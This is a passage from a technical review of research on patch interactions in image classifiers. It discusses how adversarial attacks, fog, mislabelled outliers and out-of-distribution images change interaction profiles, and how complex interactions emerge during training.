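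No published study appears to have replicated the order-by-order comparison, on either artificial or natural outliers. The work from 2025 and 2026 addresses related questions with other measures, so it is unknown whether the result holds for vision transformers or for networks with large-scale pre-training.

Recent methods would allow a stronger test. *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* describes a vision transformer trained on ImageNet with 10 per cent of the labels randomised. A penalty on memorisation lowered training accuracy on the random labels, while accuracy on images with intact labels stayed high. One could measure the interactions on the same mislabelled images with and without this penalty. If memorising the labels causes the difference at high orders, it should shrink as the penalty increases, while the interactions on normal images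 should change much less.

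## Misclassified, attacked and corrupted images

If strong high-order interactions marked atypical images in general, they should also appear on images that a network gets wrong. *Game-Theoretic Understanding of Misclassification* (2022), by Kosuke Sumiyasu, Kazuhiko Kawamoto and Hiroshi Kera, who are not part of Quanshi Zhang's group, compares interactions on correctly classified ImageNet photographs with those on three kinds of error: unaltered ("clean") photographs that the network misclassified, photographs changed by an attack, and photographs under heavy artificial fog.

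The experiments used 200 nearby pairs of patches, in 100 contexts each, from fifty images per condition. They covered two convolutional networks, ResNet-18 and AlexNet, and two small vision transformers, Swin-T and DeiT-Ti. The score was always the log-odds of the true class.

Sumiyasu and colleagues plotted the median and quartiles of Δv, the effect of one pair in one context. They interpret the median as the direction of the interactions and the distance between the quartiles as a rough measure of their strength. This measure of strength differs from the interaction strength in other studies, because effects of opposite sign in different contexts increase the distance between the quartiles but cancel in I^(m).

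| Images, compared with correctly classified clean ones | ResNet-18 | Swin-T |
|---|---|---|
| Misclassified clean images | almost no difference | mostly negative instead of positive at order 0 |
| Attacked images | strongly negative from 0.8n to 1.0n | slight negative shift, with a wide spread at middle and high orders |
| Foggy images | weaker at low orders, moderately stronger at high orders | similar but clearer, especially at 0.05n to 0.1n |

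AlexNet gave much the same results as ResNet-18. DeiT-Ti resembled Swin-T, except that its clean errors did not stand out at order 0.

### Errors on clean photographs

Sumiyasu and colleagues conclude that ResNet-18 relies on similar features whether its answer is right or wrong. The graphs cannot establish this, because small differences in interactions can add up to a wrong answer. By the efficiency property, the average interaction of order m is multiplied by n − 1 − m in the score, and these multipliers add up to 32,640 for 256 patches. Lowering the average interaction by 0.0001 at every order would therefore lower the log-odds by about 3.3, enough to reduce a probability of 84 per cent to 16 per cent.

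Medians and quartiles also hide effects that involve few patches. A pattern of ten patches contains 45 of the 32,640 possible pairs, so even very strong interactions within it would barely move the quartiles. Clean errors also range from ambiguous photographs to easy ones like the airplane that resembled a ship, and differences between them could cancel out. The ResNet-18 result therefore rules out only a large change that affects many pairs on most misclassified images.

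The contrast on Swin-T is at order 0, where 254 of the 256 patches are hidden. At this order each pair has only one context, so the measurement consists of 10,000 distinct values instead of a million. These values come from fifty images, and effects within one image are not independent. The shaded range in the graphs shows how much individual effects vary, not how far the median might move with another fifty images. DeiT-Ti showed no such contrast, so the contrast is not a general property of vision transformers, and it may not be a stable property of Swin-T either.

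### Attacks and the sign of high-order interactions

The result for attacked images has better support. In 2021, Ren and colleagues, from Zhang's group, measured the average interaction on ImageNet photographs before and after an attack. In a normally trained ResNet-18, the average at order 0.95n fell from 0.01 to −0.059, while the averages at orders below 0.5n fell only a little. Other convolutional networks and a classifier of three-dimensional shapes showed the same pattern.

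Ren and colleagues measured interactions using log-probabilities, whose upper limit could have exaggerated the difference between clean and attacked images. Sumiyasu and colleagues used log-odds, which have no upper limit, and still found strongly negative high-order interactions on ResNet-18.

Ren and colleagues write that attacks decrease high-order interactions, while Sumiyasu and colleagues write that attacked images have stronger ones. Both descriptions fit a fall from 0.01 to −0.059, though they seem to conflict, because the value drops while its absolute size grows almost sixfold. If the sign is ignored, an attacked photograph could be confused with a photograph of an hourglass, whose high-order interactions are also strong.

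Later work gives another reason to keep the sign of each interaction. In 2026, Zhang, Ren and Lou checked which set interactions also occurred in a second network of the same design, trained on the test images. Interactions found in both networks accounted for 42.7 per cent of the total positive effect but only 31.6 per cent of the total negative effect.

Sumiyasu and colleagues suggest that misclassification occurs when most interactions are negative. But redundant evidence also produces negative interactions on images that a network classifies correctly, so a negative interaction is not in itself a sign of error. In their shark example, most pairs with strongly positive effects lie on the shark's body, and most pairs with strongly negative effects at middle orders lie there too. They attribute the negative effects to overfitting, but a simpler explanation is that two patches of shark skin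 can replace each other.

### Why attacks appear at high orders

An attacker normally designs the changes for the complete image, and masking a patch removes both the change and the content there. In an invented example, suppose the log-odds of the true class are −5 when the image is fully masked, 1 when half of the attacked image is visible and −6 when all of it is visible. The log-odds rise at first because patches of the real object appear, then fall as the attack becomes complete. Because the curve of log-odds bends downwards, the average interaction must be negative at some orders. If the log-odds fall only once most of the image is visible, those are high orders.

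Ren and colleagues call low-order interactions naturally robust to attacks, and argue that attacks affect interactions in larger contexts more because those contexts contain more of the perturbation. But measuring an interaction at order 0.1n hides about nine tenths of the perturbation, so low-order interactions may look robust only because most of the attack is missing. Attacks designed to work on heavily masked images would test this.

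By the same reasoning, high-order interactions should have the opposite sign for the class that the network wrongly chooses, since its score jumps as the attack becomes complete. Ren and colleagues found that high-order interactions for this class increased. An attacked image scored for the wrong class thus has positive high-order interactions, like the randomly labelled outliers. These similar profiles can have different causes, because an attack exploits a network that has already been trained, while the outliers are among the images it was trained on.

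The size of the change also depends on the strength of the attack. As Ren and colleagues strengthened an attack, the fall at order 0.95n grew from 0.23 to 0.61. Sumiyasu and colleagues let each pixel change by up to 16 times the amount that had already fooled ResNet-18 on 99.6 per cent of images. Their attacked images are therefore extreme cases, and images that barely cross the boundary between two classes may differ less from clean ones.

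Ren and colleagues tried to test the role of high-order interactions by removing them. They replaced scattered pixels in attacked images with the average of the surrounding pixels, which leaves no large context intact. Replacing 30 per cent of the pixels restored the right answer for 44 per cent of the images that had fooled a normally trained ResNet-18. Masking one square that covered a quarter of the image restored it for only 7 per cent. But averaging over neighbouring pixels also smooths away fine perturbations, so it might have restored the right answers even if interactions played no part.

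Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) propose an explanation of attacks that does not involve patches. In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, they argue that networks represent more features than they have internal dimensions, so a change aimed at one feature also affects others. They found the predicted structure in attacks on vision transformers. This overlap between features could produce interactions between patches, but nobody appears to have measured both on the same images.

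### Networks trained to resist attacks

In adversarial training, a network learns from attacked images with their correct labels. Ren and colleagues compared such networks with normally trained ones, adjusting the attacks so that the raw score of the true class fell by about 8 in every image. For ResNet-18, they also reported what share of the total absolute change in average interaction came from each of 11 orders, eight of which are shown in the table. In the weighted rows, each share is multiplied by that order's weight in the score, and the results are scaled so that the largest is 1.

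| Context order | 0.1n | 0.3n | 0.4n | 0.5n | 0.7n | 0.8n | 0.9n | 0.95n |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal training: share of the change | 0.3% | 0.8% | 1.4% | 2.1% | 6.6% | 10.3% | 21.9% | 38.3% |
| Normal training: weighted | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.38 | 0.48 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| Adversarial training: share of the change | 1.6% | 5.5% | 8.2% | 9.5% | 10.0% | 10.8% | 14.4% | 16.0% |
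| Adversarial training: weighted | 0.29 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.61 | 0.44 | 0.29 | 0.16 |

In the normally trained network, 60 per cent of the measured change is at the two highest orders. After weighting, the contributions to the score are nearly equal from 0.7n to 0.95n, and the contribution at 0.5n is still about half as large. Attacks on this network act mainly through high orders, but less exclusively than they appear to before weighting.

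The weighted change in the adversarially trained network is largest around 0.4n to 0.5n. A successful attack on this network seems to have much of its effect even when half the image is hidden, so it depends less on the whole perturbation being present. Ren and colleagues found a similar shift towards lower orders in a ResNet-50 made more robust by a different method, training with random noise.

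Ren and colleagues attribute the robustness to differences in low-order interactions. Interactions in adversarially trained networks had higher disentanglement, especially at low orders, which they take to mean that small combinations of patches are specific to one category. If the parts of a peacock clearly indicate "peacock", an attacker cannot easily combine them into evidence for "bicycle". This explanation is plausible, but disentanglement alone cannot show that a combination is specific to one category. The comparison also does not show that the low-order interactions cause the robustness, because adversarial training changes much else in a network.

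### Fog and noise

Fog weakened low-order interactions and moderately strengthened high-order ones. Sumiyasu and colleagues interpret this as the network losing useful local combinations and gaining spurious global ones. The high-order change may have a simpler explanation. Fog weakens the evidence in an image, so the last few patches added may still affect the output, whereas a clear photograph may provide enough evidence well before all its patches are present.

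The low-order change could partly come from masking, which alters grey, foggy patches less than clear ones. But Gaussian noise, which adds random variation to the pixels, also weakened low-order interactions and strengthened high-order ones in every network except AlexNet. Noise does not make patches uniform, so the masking colour is unlikely to explain the whole result.

Every foggy image in the comparison was misclassified, and every clean image in the reference group was classified correctly, so the comparison can't separate the effect of fog from that of error. The ResNet-18 results suggest that fog matters more, because misclassified clean images on that network had almost the same profile as correctly classified ones. If so, the profile indicates how the image has changed but is little help in predicting whether the network will misclassify it.

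A network can misclassify an image without unusual high-order interactions, as ResNet-18 and AlexNet did with clean photographs. Attacks, fog, noise and random labels can all affect high-order interactions, so unusual ones are not specific to one kind of atypical image. Ren and colleagues report that the average interaction separated attacked from normal images better than a measure of fine detail did. They did not include foggy or noisy images in that test, and a detector based on high-order interactions might confuse these with attacks.

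### Convolutional networks and vision transformers

Deng and colleagues found the same U-shaped profile in both families of network, so the unsigned measure barely separates them. Signed effects on correctly classified images were also similar in ResNet-18 and Swin-T, except at order 0, where the middle half of the effects was entirely positive for Swin-T but included both signs for ResNet-18. Sumiyasu and colleagues conclude that Swin-T makes more use of local cooperation between patches.

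Masking may account for some of this difference. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, blacked out parts of photographs and found that a ResNet-50's predictions shifted towards a few unrelated classes, such as "maze" and "crossword puzzle". When a quarter of the image was hidden, its changed predictions were mostly unrelated to the picture. A vision transformer can skip missing patches, and its predictions stayed reasonable when it did. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) gives more examples of partly masked photographs that transformers classify correctly by skipping the missing patches and that a ResNet-50 misclassifies.

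Transformers lose this advantage when the hidden patches remain in the input as blank squares. Sridhar and colleagues found masking bias in a vision transformer under those conditions. Sumiyasu and colleagues masked pixels, so bias may have affected all four of their networks to different degrees. The bias is likely to matter most at order 0, where the networks also differed most clearly.

The milder effect of attacks on Swin-T is hard to interpret for another reason. Sumiyasu and colleagues connect it with greater robustness, and a very weak attack did fool Swin-T on fewer images than ResNet-18 (54.5 per cent compared with 65.2 per cent). But at the strength used for measuring interactions, the attack fooled both networks every time, so the smaller change in interactions did not mean fewer errors.

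Recent work also gives reason to doubt that this robustness comes from the transformer design. According to *In Transformer We Trust?* (2026), early claims that vision transformers were more robust were often based on comparisons between large, heavily pre-trained transformers and smaller convolutional networks. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026) cites a comparison in which transformers had no inherent advantage against attacks when trained in the same way as convolutional networks. Swin-T and ResNet-18 differ in too many ways for a comparison of these two networks alone to show whether the transformer design is responsible.

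Sumiyasu and colleagues also found that attacked images made with ResNet-18 fooled other networks more often if their high-order interactions were above the median, whereas those made with Swin-T did so less often. If this test used the same fifty images, each half contained only 25, so a single image would change a half's success rate by 4 percentage points.

Transformers also differ from one another. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) describes tests of how well networks recognise an object from the arrangement of its parts. One strong transformer, DINOv2, depended on attention between patches more than two steps apart, while a weaker one depended on it less. Sumiyasu and colleagues measured only pairs of nearby patches, so distant patches could affect their results only as part of the context.

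A follow-up by the same three researchers, *Identifying Important Group of Pixels using Interactions* (2024), improved the measurement for transformers. It used the same patches as a standard vision transformer, deleted hidden patches instead of colouring them, and used 1,000 images. The networks had classified all the images correctly, so it could not test the earlier findings about errors. No study since 2025 appears to have applied these improvements to misclassified, attacked or corrupted images.

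## Images from outside the training distribution

An image of something outside the training classes has no correct label, unlike a misclassified, attacked or corrupted image. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of identifying such images from the network's response. Cheng, Jiang and Li (2025), in *A Unified Interpretation of Training-Time Out-of-Distribution Detection*, used set interactions to explain why some networks do this better than others and why some images are harder to detect. Xu Cheng also led the 2021 outlier experiment in Zhang's group, so the study is not a fully independent test of that group's ideas.

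### Scores, thresholds and error rates

A detector scores each image and accepts it as in-distribution if the score reaches a threshold. The simplest score is the network's highest class probability, on the assumption that a network is less confident about unfamiliar images. Other scores are based on the distance between the network's internal features for the image and those for the training images.

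Two numbers, FPR95 and AUROC, summarise a detector's performance. FPR95 is the share of OOD images that the detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95 per cent of the in-distribution test images. Lower is better, and an uninformative score would give 95 per cent. AUROC, which needs no threshold, is the probability that a randomly chosen in-distribution image scores higher than a randomly chosen OOD image, so 50 per cent is chance and 100 per cent is perfect. If three in-distribution images score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6 and two OOD images score 0.7 and 0.3, the in-distribution image scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 83 per cent.

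### Four training methods with a similar profile

Some methods improve detection by changing how the network trains. Cheng, Jiang and Li compared four of them with plain training. LogitNorm comes from *Mitigating Neural Network Overconfidence with Logit Normalization* by Wei, Xie and colleagues (2022). They noticed that once the network classifies a training image correctly, training can still lower the loss by scaling up all the class scores. Doubling the scores 2 and 1 leaves the predicted class unchanged but raises its probability from 73 to 88 per cent. Over many training steps, this makes the network overconfident on familiar and unfamiliar images alike. LogitNorm divides the list of class scores by its length during training, so scaling up the scores no longer lowers the loss.

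*T2FNorm* (Regmi, Panthi and colleagues, 2023) applies the same idea one step earlier, to the features from which the network computes its class scores. It omits the division when scoring images for detection, so differences in feature size are preserved. CSI and DAL instead add artificially shifted data during training.

Cheng, Jiang and Li trained ResNet-18, ResNet-34 and WideResNet-40-2 networks on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes. The OOD images came from SVHN (photographs of house numbers), Textures, Tiny ImageNet and whichever CIFAR set the network had not trained on. For each network they calculated the relative strength of each set order on the OOD images:

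R(m) = the mean of |H(S)| over all sets of m patches and all OOD images, divided by the sum of these means over all orders

Cheng, Jiang and Li then subtracted R(m) for the plainly trained network from R(m) for the specially trained one. For all four methods, the difference was positive for m above 0.75n and negative for m below 0.25n. They conclude that the methods work by making networks encode more complex interactions. They reason that small patterns, such as a patch of blue sky, occur in both familiar and unfamiliar images, while large combinations are distinctive enough to distinguish the two.

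"High order" has a narrower meaning here than in the outlier experiment. Cheng, Jiang and Li report in their supplement that they divided each image into 64 patches and chose 12 at random from the central 36, so n is 12. Interactions of order above 0.75n therefore involve 10, 11 or 12 patches, less than a fifth of the image. To check whether the choice of patches mattered, they compared the profiles from two random choices on each of four images. The similarities were between 0.82 and 0.89, where 1 means identical. If the two profiles have the same total, a similarity of 0.85 means about 8 per cent of the strength has moved between orders. Many of the reported differences between training methods are no larger than that, although averaging over images should make them more reliable than a single profile.

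R(m) is a normalised strength, so it can rise at high orders without any high-order interaction becoming stronger. A network would show this profile if it stopped responding to small, familiar-looking parts of OOD images and nothing else changed.

Irregular outputs could also shift the profile towards high orders, because they affect H(S) more as the set S grows. If a network gave every masked version of a 12-patch image an independent random score, orders 10 to 12 would have about 66 per cent of the relative strength, and orders 1 and 2 less than 2 per cent. Methods like LogitNorm make networks less certain about images from outside the training distribution. If this reduces the systematic effects of the patches but leaves small irregularities, the profile shifts towards high orders even though the network hasn't learned any complex pattern.

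A comparison with in-distribution images would help separate these possibilities, but Cheng, Jiang and Li report the difference in R(m) only for OOD images. If the same difference appeared on ordinary test images, it would not explain why the two groups became easier to tell apart.

The result is also in some tension with the sparsity proof that Cheng, Jiang and Li cite, which assumes there are no interactions of very high order. *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* defends this assumption by arguing that such interactions are usually over-fitted patterns that a well-trained network is unlikely to learn.

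### Suppressing high or low orders

Cheng, Jiang and Li tested whether high-order interactions cause better detection by training networks with an extra loss, similar to but simpler than the losses Deng and colleagues used to control interaction order. The extra loss penalised orders from 0.7n to n in "low-order" networks and orders up to 0.3n in "high-order" networks. The table gives the AUROC of these networks and the earlier ones, in per cent, averaged over the four OOD datasets.

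| Training | CIFAR-10: ResNet-18 | ResNet-34 | WideResNet | CIFAR-100: ResNet-18 | ResNet-34 | WideResNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 88.48 | 89.12 | 89.02 | 78.15 | 78.30 | 76.90 |
| Low-order | 73.07 | 69.29 | 70.16 | 51.52 | 58.77 | 54.46 |
| High-order | 89.53 | 88.97 | 86.63 | 79.45 | 77.28 | 73.92 |
| LogitNorm | 92.63 | 91.74 | 90.72 | 81.86 | 82.30 | 79.61 |
| T2FNorm | 93.15 | 94.57 | 95.54 | 82.55 | 81.38 | 82.49 |
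| CSI | 94.96 | 96.56 | 95.66 | 85.93 | 86.11 | 83.44 |
| DAL | 96.94 | 96.70 | 96.05 | 87.82 | 87.15 | 87.87 |

The penalty on high orders lowered AUROC by 15 to 27 percentage points, leaving the low-order ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100 barely better than chance. The penalty on low orders had little effect, raising AUROC by about one point on ResNet-18 and lowering it by up to three points on the other two networks. This contrast is the best evidence in the study that detection depends on something that only the first penalty removes.

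But the high-order networks also count against the proposed mechanism. If the four training methods worked by shifting networks towards complex interactions, a loss that forces the same shift should bring a similar improvement. The methods raised AUROC by 1.7 to 11 points in every case, while the forced shift lowered it in four of six cases. High-order interactions may be necessary for good detection, but increasing their share is not enough.

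### Other effects of the penalty

The causal claim holds only if the penalty affects the intended interaction orders and little else. Like the suppressing loss of Deng and colleagues, the penalty compares mean scores at two levels of masking and trains the network so that their difference contains little information about the class. Unlike that loss, it does not rescale the mean score from the heavier masking.

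For the low-order networks, the difference comes from revealing the last 30 per cent of the image, which can complete a pattern of any size. With ten patches, a set interaction appears in the difference unless all its patches were among the first seven. An interaction of eight or more patches counts in full, one of five patches counts at 92 per cent, one of three at 71 per cent, a pair at 53 per cent and a single patch at 30 per cent. The theorem that Cheng, Jiang and Li prove also gives weight to orders below the intended range. They answer that, in practice, relative strength fell only in the intended range. But relative strengths always add up to one, so this shows only that high orders shrank more than the others, which may also have shrunk.

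The loss for the high-order networks is better targeted. It compares images with three of ten patches visible to fully masked images, so it weights the effect of a single patch at 30 per cent, the interaction of a pair at 7 per cent and the interaction of a set of three at less than 1 per cent. It therefore acts mostly on the individual effects of patches and only weakly on interactions.

Both losses also change how confident a network is about damaged pictures, which could affect detection directly. A low-order network is trained to keep the differences between its class scores the same when 30 per cent of the image is missing. It therefore learns to be as confident about a picture full of blank squares as about an intact one, whereas a detector based on confidence needs the network to be less confident about unusual pictures. A high-order network learns to treat a mostly hidden picture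 like a blank one, which resembles outlier exposure, a standard method that trains networks to be uncertain about a collection of OOD images. On this account, the low-order networks detect OOD images badly because they are confident about unusual inputs in general, whatever the size of the patterns they use.

The networks' ordinary accuracy could also explain this, but neither the paper nor its supplement reports it for any of them. Deng and colleagues found that test accuracies stayed close when they suppressed high context orders in small networks for tabular data, but they used a different loss formula and different networks.

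Accuracy can affect detection. Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *One Model, Many Behaviors*, tested 21 detectors on 56 ResNet-50 networks that differed only in their training. More accurate networks tended to detect OOD images better (a rank correlation of 0.38) up to 76 per cent accuracy, the level of the standard network. Beyond that point, detection became slightly worse. So if the penalty on high orders also made the networks less accurate, some of the fall in AUROC would be expected. A modest loss of accuracy seems unlikely to explain a fall almost to chance, but the published results do not rule out a large loss.

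Krumpl and colleagues also calculated AUROC separately for in-distribution images that a network classified correctly and those it misclassified. Doing this for the low-order networks would show whether they still separate OOD images from the images they classify correctly. It would also help to know which detection score Cheng, Jiang and Li used, since they do not name it and the choice can make a large difference. CSI, for example, uses its own score, which Kaur and colleagues describe as the similarity to the nearest training image, adjusted for the size of the features.

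### Near-OOD and far-OOD images

Near-OOD images are usually harder to detect than far-OOD ones. *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition* (2024) attributes this partly to a "familiarity trap", in which a network tends to mistake a new class for a similar known class with high confidence. Cheng, Jiang and Li looked for a counterpart to this in the interactions between features. They treated Tiny ImageNet and the CIFAR set not used for training as near-OOD, and SVHN and Textures as far-OOD.

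For each group of images, the researchers averaged the effect of every set of patches over the images, which gave one list of numbers per group. They compared two lists by their Jaccard similarity. This measure splits each list into its positive values and the sizes of its negative values, with zeros filling the gaps. It then adds up the smaller of the two lists' values at each position and divides the result by the sum of the larger values. For example, the lists (2, −1) and (1, 1) have positive parts (2, 0) and (1, 1) and negative parts of sizes (0, 1) and (0, 0). The smaller values add up to 1 and the larger ones to 4, so the similarity is 0.25. Identical lists have a similarity of 1.

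In the plainly trained networks, interactions on near-OOD images resembled those on in-distribution images much more than interactions on far-OOD images did. All four special training methods reduced this resemblance for both kinds of OOD image. According to Cheng, Jiang and Li, the first result explains why near-OOD images are hard to detect, and the second shows how the training methods help.

However, Jaccard similarity depends on the size of the interactions as well as their pattern. If every interaction on an OOD image were exactly half as large as on a familiar one, the similarity would be 0.5 even though the network combined the patches in the same way. The effects of all the sets add up to the score gained by showing the chosen patches, so lower confidence in the complete image tends to go with smaller effects and a lower similarity. Wei and colleagues give an example in which a network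 trained without LogitNorm is almost certain about both a familiar and an OOD image, while one trained with it gives them probabilities of 66 and 14 per cent (log-odds of about 0.7 and −1.8). In such a case, the similarity would probably fall simply because the confidence did, so the fall would reflect the improvement in detection without explaining it.

Averaging over images is also a problem because the same grid position shows different things in different photographs. The average probably loses much of what distinguishes one set of patches from another of the same size. The result then depends largely on how the average score rises as more patches appear, which could be measured without calculating any interactions. Dividing each list by its total size, and comparing images with matching parts, would be a stronger test of whether near-OOD images share patterns with familiar ones.

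The choice of class matters less. For in-distribution images, v is the log-odds of the true class. OOD images have no true class, so Cheng, Jiang and Li use the class that the network predicts. The two rules pick the same class for every in-distribution image that the network classifies correctly. When the network misclassifies an in-distribution image, the true class scores lower than the predicted one, whereas an OOD image is always scored for its highest-scoring class. This difference can distort the similarities, especially in networks that make many errors. It cannot by itself explain the contrast between near-OOD and far-OOD images, because both are scored for the predicted class. It also does not affect the comparison of training methods in R(m), which involves only OOD images, although two networks may predict different classes for the same image.

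Distance from the training data does not reliably predict how hard an image is to detect. Li, Lu and their co-authors found that detectors using the confidence of ImageNet networks performed at chance on the striped images in Textures, one of the two far-OOD sets in the interaction study. *Breaking Semantic Hegemony* (2026) describes a similar failure on simple geometric structures. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) reports that networks trained on a single kind of image can lose sensitivity to changes in the kind of image. Adding a training loss that restored this sensitivity reduced FPR95 by more than ten percentage points for several detectors based on feature distances.

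### Explanations without interactions

Several accounts of OOD detection explain much of the same evidence without mentioning interactions. Dietterich and Guyer (2022), in *The Familiarity Hypothesis*, argue that detectors respond to the absence of familiar features rather than the presence of new ones. Regmi and colleagues explain T2FNorm in this way. A feature activates when an image contains a pattern the network has learned, so an image with few such patterns activates few features and produces low confidence. Consistent with this, Wang, Vaze and Han (2024), in *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, found that scores sensitive to feature magnitude still worked well on large datasets, whereas outlier exposure performed poorly.

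The familiarity hypothesis could also accommodate complex interactions. Combinations of many patches are harder to satisfy than small ones, so an unfamiliar image is more likely to lack them. For the same reason, they can be useful for rejecting unfamiliar images but a poor guide to new images of a known class. If so, high-order interactions should be weaker on OOD images than on familiar ones. Cheng, Jiang and Li found only that the share of high-order interactions on OOD images rises with better training, which does not test this prediction.

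*Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (2023) offers an even simpler explanation for images very far from the training data. As inputs move further from that data, a network's predictions often converge towards a constant, close to the best prediction possible without seeing the input. If the network also gives this constant prediction for masked versions of a far-OOD image, revealing patches doesn't change the output, and all the interactions approach zero. Their similarity to the interactions on familiar images would then be low, as in the experiment.

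According to Li, Lu and their co-authors, near-OOD images are difficult for a different reason: the classifier may never have learned the features that distinguish a new class. To measure this limit, they trained a simple classifier on the internal features of both in-distribution and OOD images, which gave it information that no real detector has. It still could not separate the two groups completely. Even with the largest network they tested, pre-trained on images from the internet, the error on a difficult near-OOD set was over 5 per cent. If their explanation is right, the two groups should also have similar interactions, because images with the same internal features receive the same class scores.

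They also found that uncertainty about the label differs from being OOD. Many ordinary ImageNet photographs show objects from several classes, and networks' predictions for them are rightly uncertain. Detectors separated these photographs from OOD images with an AUROC of only about 60 per cent. Outlier exposure does not remove the confusion. It improved detection on most sets of new classes but lowered accuracy by more than ten percentage points on known classes whose appearance had changed.

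Researchers have also studied how tightly a network groups the features of each class. Late in training, the features of all images in a class tend to converge on a single point, a process called neural collapse. *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning* (2025) found that stronger collapse improves detection but makes the features less useful for new kinds of data. *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026), however, reports that a loss forcing each class into a compact cluster harmed detection. Compactness, like the order of the interactions, is therefore not a complete explanation.

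No study from 2026 appears to have repeated the interaction experiments on either ResNets or vision transformers. A useful test would compare OOD images with the same feature size and prediction confidence, and check whether their interactions still predict which ones a detector misses. If they do not, interactions add nothing to feature size and confidence as predictors of missed images.

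## How complex interactions appear on particular samples during training

Researchers have also measured set interactions at several points during training, because measurements on a finished network cannot show when it came to rely on complex interactions or whether it did so for all images at once.

### Two phases of training

In *Two-Phase Dynamics of Interactions*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) followed classifiers of images, film reviews and three-dimensional shapes through 512 epochs (passes through the training data). For each image, they chose ten patches at random from an early layer. They then added up the sizes of the salient interactions of each order, separately for positive and negative effects.

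Before training, when the parameters are random, middle-order interactions dominate. If the interactions are noise of similar size, this is because ten patches, for example, form 252 sets of five but only ten sets of one and one set of ten, so the total is largest at the middle orders. Averaging over the sets of each order instead of summing, as Cheng, Jiang and Li did for OOD images, moves the noise to the highest orders.

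In the first phase of training, middle- and high-order interactions fade and low-order ones grow, until most networks have almost only low-order interactions. In the second phase, interactions of gradually higher orders appear. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the Dynamics of a DNN Learning Symbolic Interactions*, found the same two phases in similar networks.

The threshold for a salient interaction may cause part of the early fading. Ren and colleagues set it at 3 per cent of the average difference in score between complete and fully masked images. An untrained network gives both nearly the same score, so the threshold is low and even tiny effects count as salient. If the difference grows from 0.1 to 10 during training, the threshold rises from 0.003 to 0.3, and a random effect that stays at 0.05 is no longer counted.

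Zhang, Lin and colleagues mark the start of the second phase at the epoch when the gap between test loss and training loss begins to widen, so it is partly by definition that the gap stays small in the first phase and widens in the second. They found that most networks had only the simplest interactions just before that epoch and acquired more complex ones after it. Test accuracy kept rising in the second phase, so complex interactions begin to appear while a network is still getting better at classifying new images.

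Zhang, Lin and colleagues also trained some networks with wrong labels on 0.17 per cent of the training images. These networks used interactions of much higher set order on the mislabelled images than on ordinary ones. This fits the 2021 outlier experiment, although that experiment measured context order rather than set order.

### Why complex interactions might come later

Ren and colleagues explain the second phase by treating training as the gradual removal of noise from the parameters. The noise makes every score uncertain, and the variance it adds to a set interaction of k patches is proportional to 2^k. While the noise is strong, relying on large sets adds more error than it removes.

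To make this precise, they assume that at each noise level σ² the network has the set interactions that best reproduce the finished network's scores over all masked versions of an image. Suppose the finished network has only one set interaction, with k patches and an effect of w\*. A random mask leaves all k patches visible with probability 1/2^k, so an effect of w instead of w\* causes an average squared error of (w\* − w)²/2^k. The noise adds 2^k × σ² × w². The total is smallest when

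w = w\* / (1 + 4^k × σ²)

The table gives w as a percentage of w\* at two noise levels.

| Set order k | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ² = 0.01 | 96% | 86% | 61% | 28% | 9% | 2% | 0.2% |
| σ² = 0.0001 | 100% | 100% | 99% | 98% | 91% | 71% | 13% |

As the noise falls, the gap between larger and smaller sets narrows. The formula is more complicated for several interactions at once, but Ren and colleagues checked numerically that the same pattern holds.

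Their predicted distributions matched the measured ones well in the second phase. However, they took the final interactions from the trained network and chose σ² at each epoch to give the best match. The theory therefore describes the order in which interactions grow, but does not predict when they will grow or which images will end up with complex ones. It also explains less about the first phase, which Ren and colleagues describe as the decay of the random initial interactions.

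### Later versions of the account

In February 2025, *Revisiting Generalization Power of a DNN in Terms of Symbolic Interactions* revised the description of the second phase, reporting that the interactions that emerge during it peak at middle set orders, much like the noise in an untrained network. The paper attributes this to the network adjusting its parameters to fit a few hard images, which acts like random noise on most others. The evidence for the peak is indirect. The paper takes the absolute difference between the normalised strengths at the end of the first phase and those in the second, so interactions that weaken count as much as new ones.

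He, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report: Quantifying and Analyzing the Generalization Power of a DNN*, divided training into three phases. They counted an interaction as generalising if a network trained on the test images shared it. In the first phase, many interactions that do not generalise disappear, leaving a few simple ones that do. In the second, new interactions become more complex and fewer of them generalise, while the test loss falls more and more slowly. In the third, most new interactions are complex and do not generalise, and the test loss may rise. Complex interactions therefore start to appear before further training stops helping.

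The most recent version, from August 2026, returns to two phases. Zhang, Ren and Lou trained a VGG-16 on Tiny ImageNet for 256 epochs and measured its interactions on 200 validation images, which it had never trained on. Interactions of set orders 1 and 2 already dominated after eight epochs, and middle- and high-order ones grew later. These late interactions cannot come from memorising the validation images, so fitting the training images must have changed how the network responds to other images too, as the noise explanation suggests.

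### Identifying confusing samples

All these profiles are averages over images, and an average can rise because every image changes a little or because a few change a lot. In their February 2025 study, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues report something closer to the second case. Complex interactions with largely cancelling effects appeared on a minority of images, the confusing samples, while the network still classified the others mainly through simple interactions. They do not say how large this minority was.

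This seems to conflict with the idea that late interactions resemble noise on most training images, although the two papers share three authors and appeared in the same month. Both descriptions could be correct if the noise is weak on most images and strong on a few. Checking this would require measuring how the change varies across individual images.

To identify confusing samples, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues calculate the average set order of the interactions on each image:

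Average order = Σ over k of k × [ P(k) + Q(k) ], divided by Σ over k of [ P(k) + Q(k) ]

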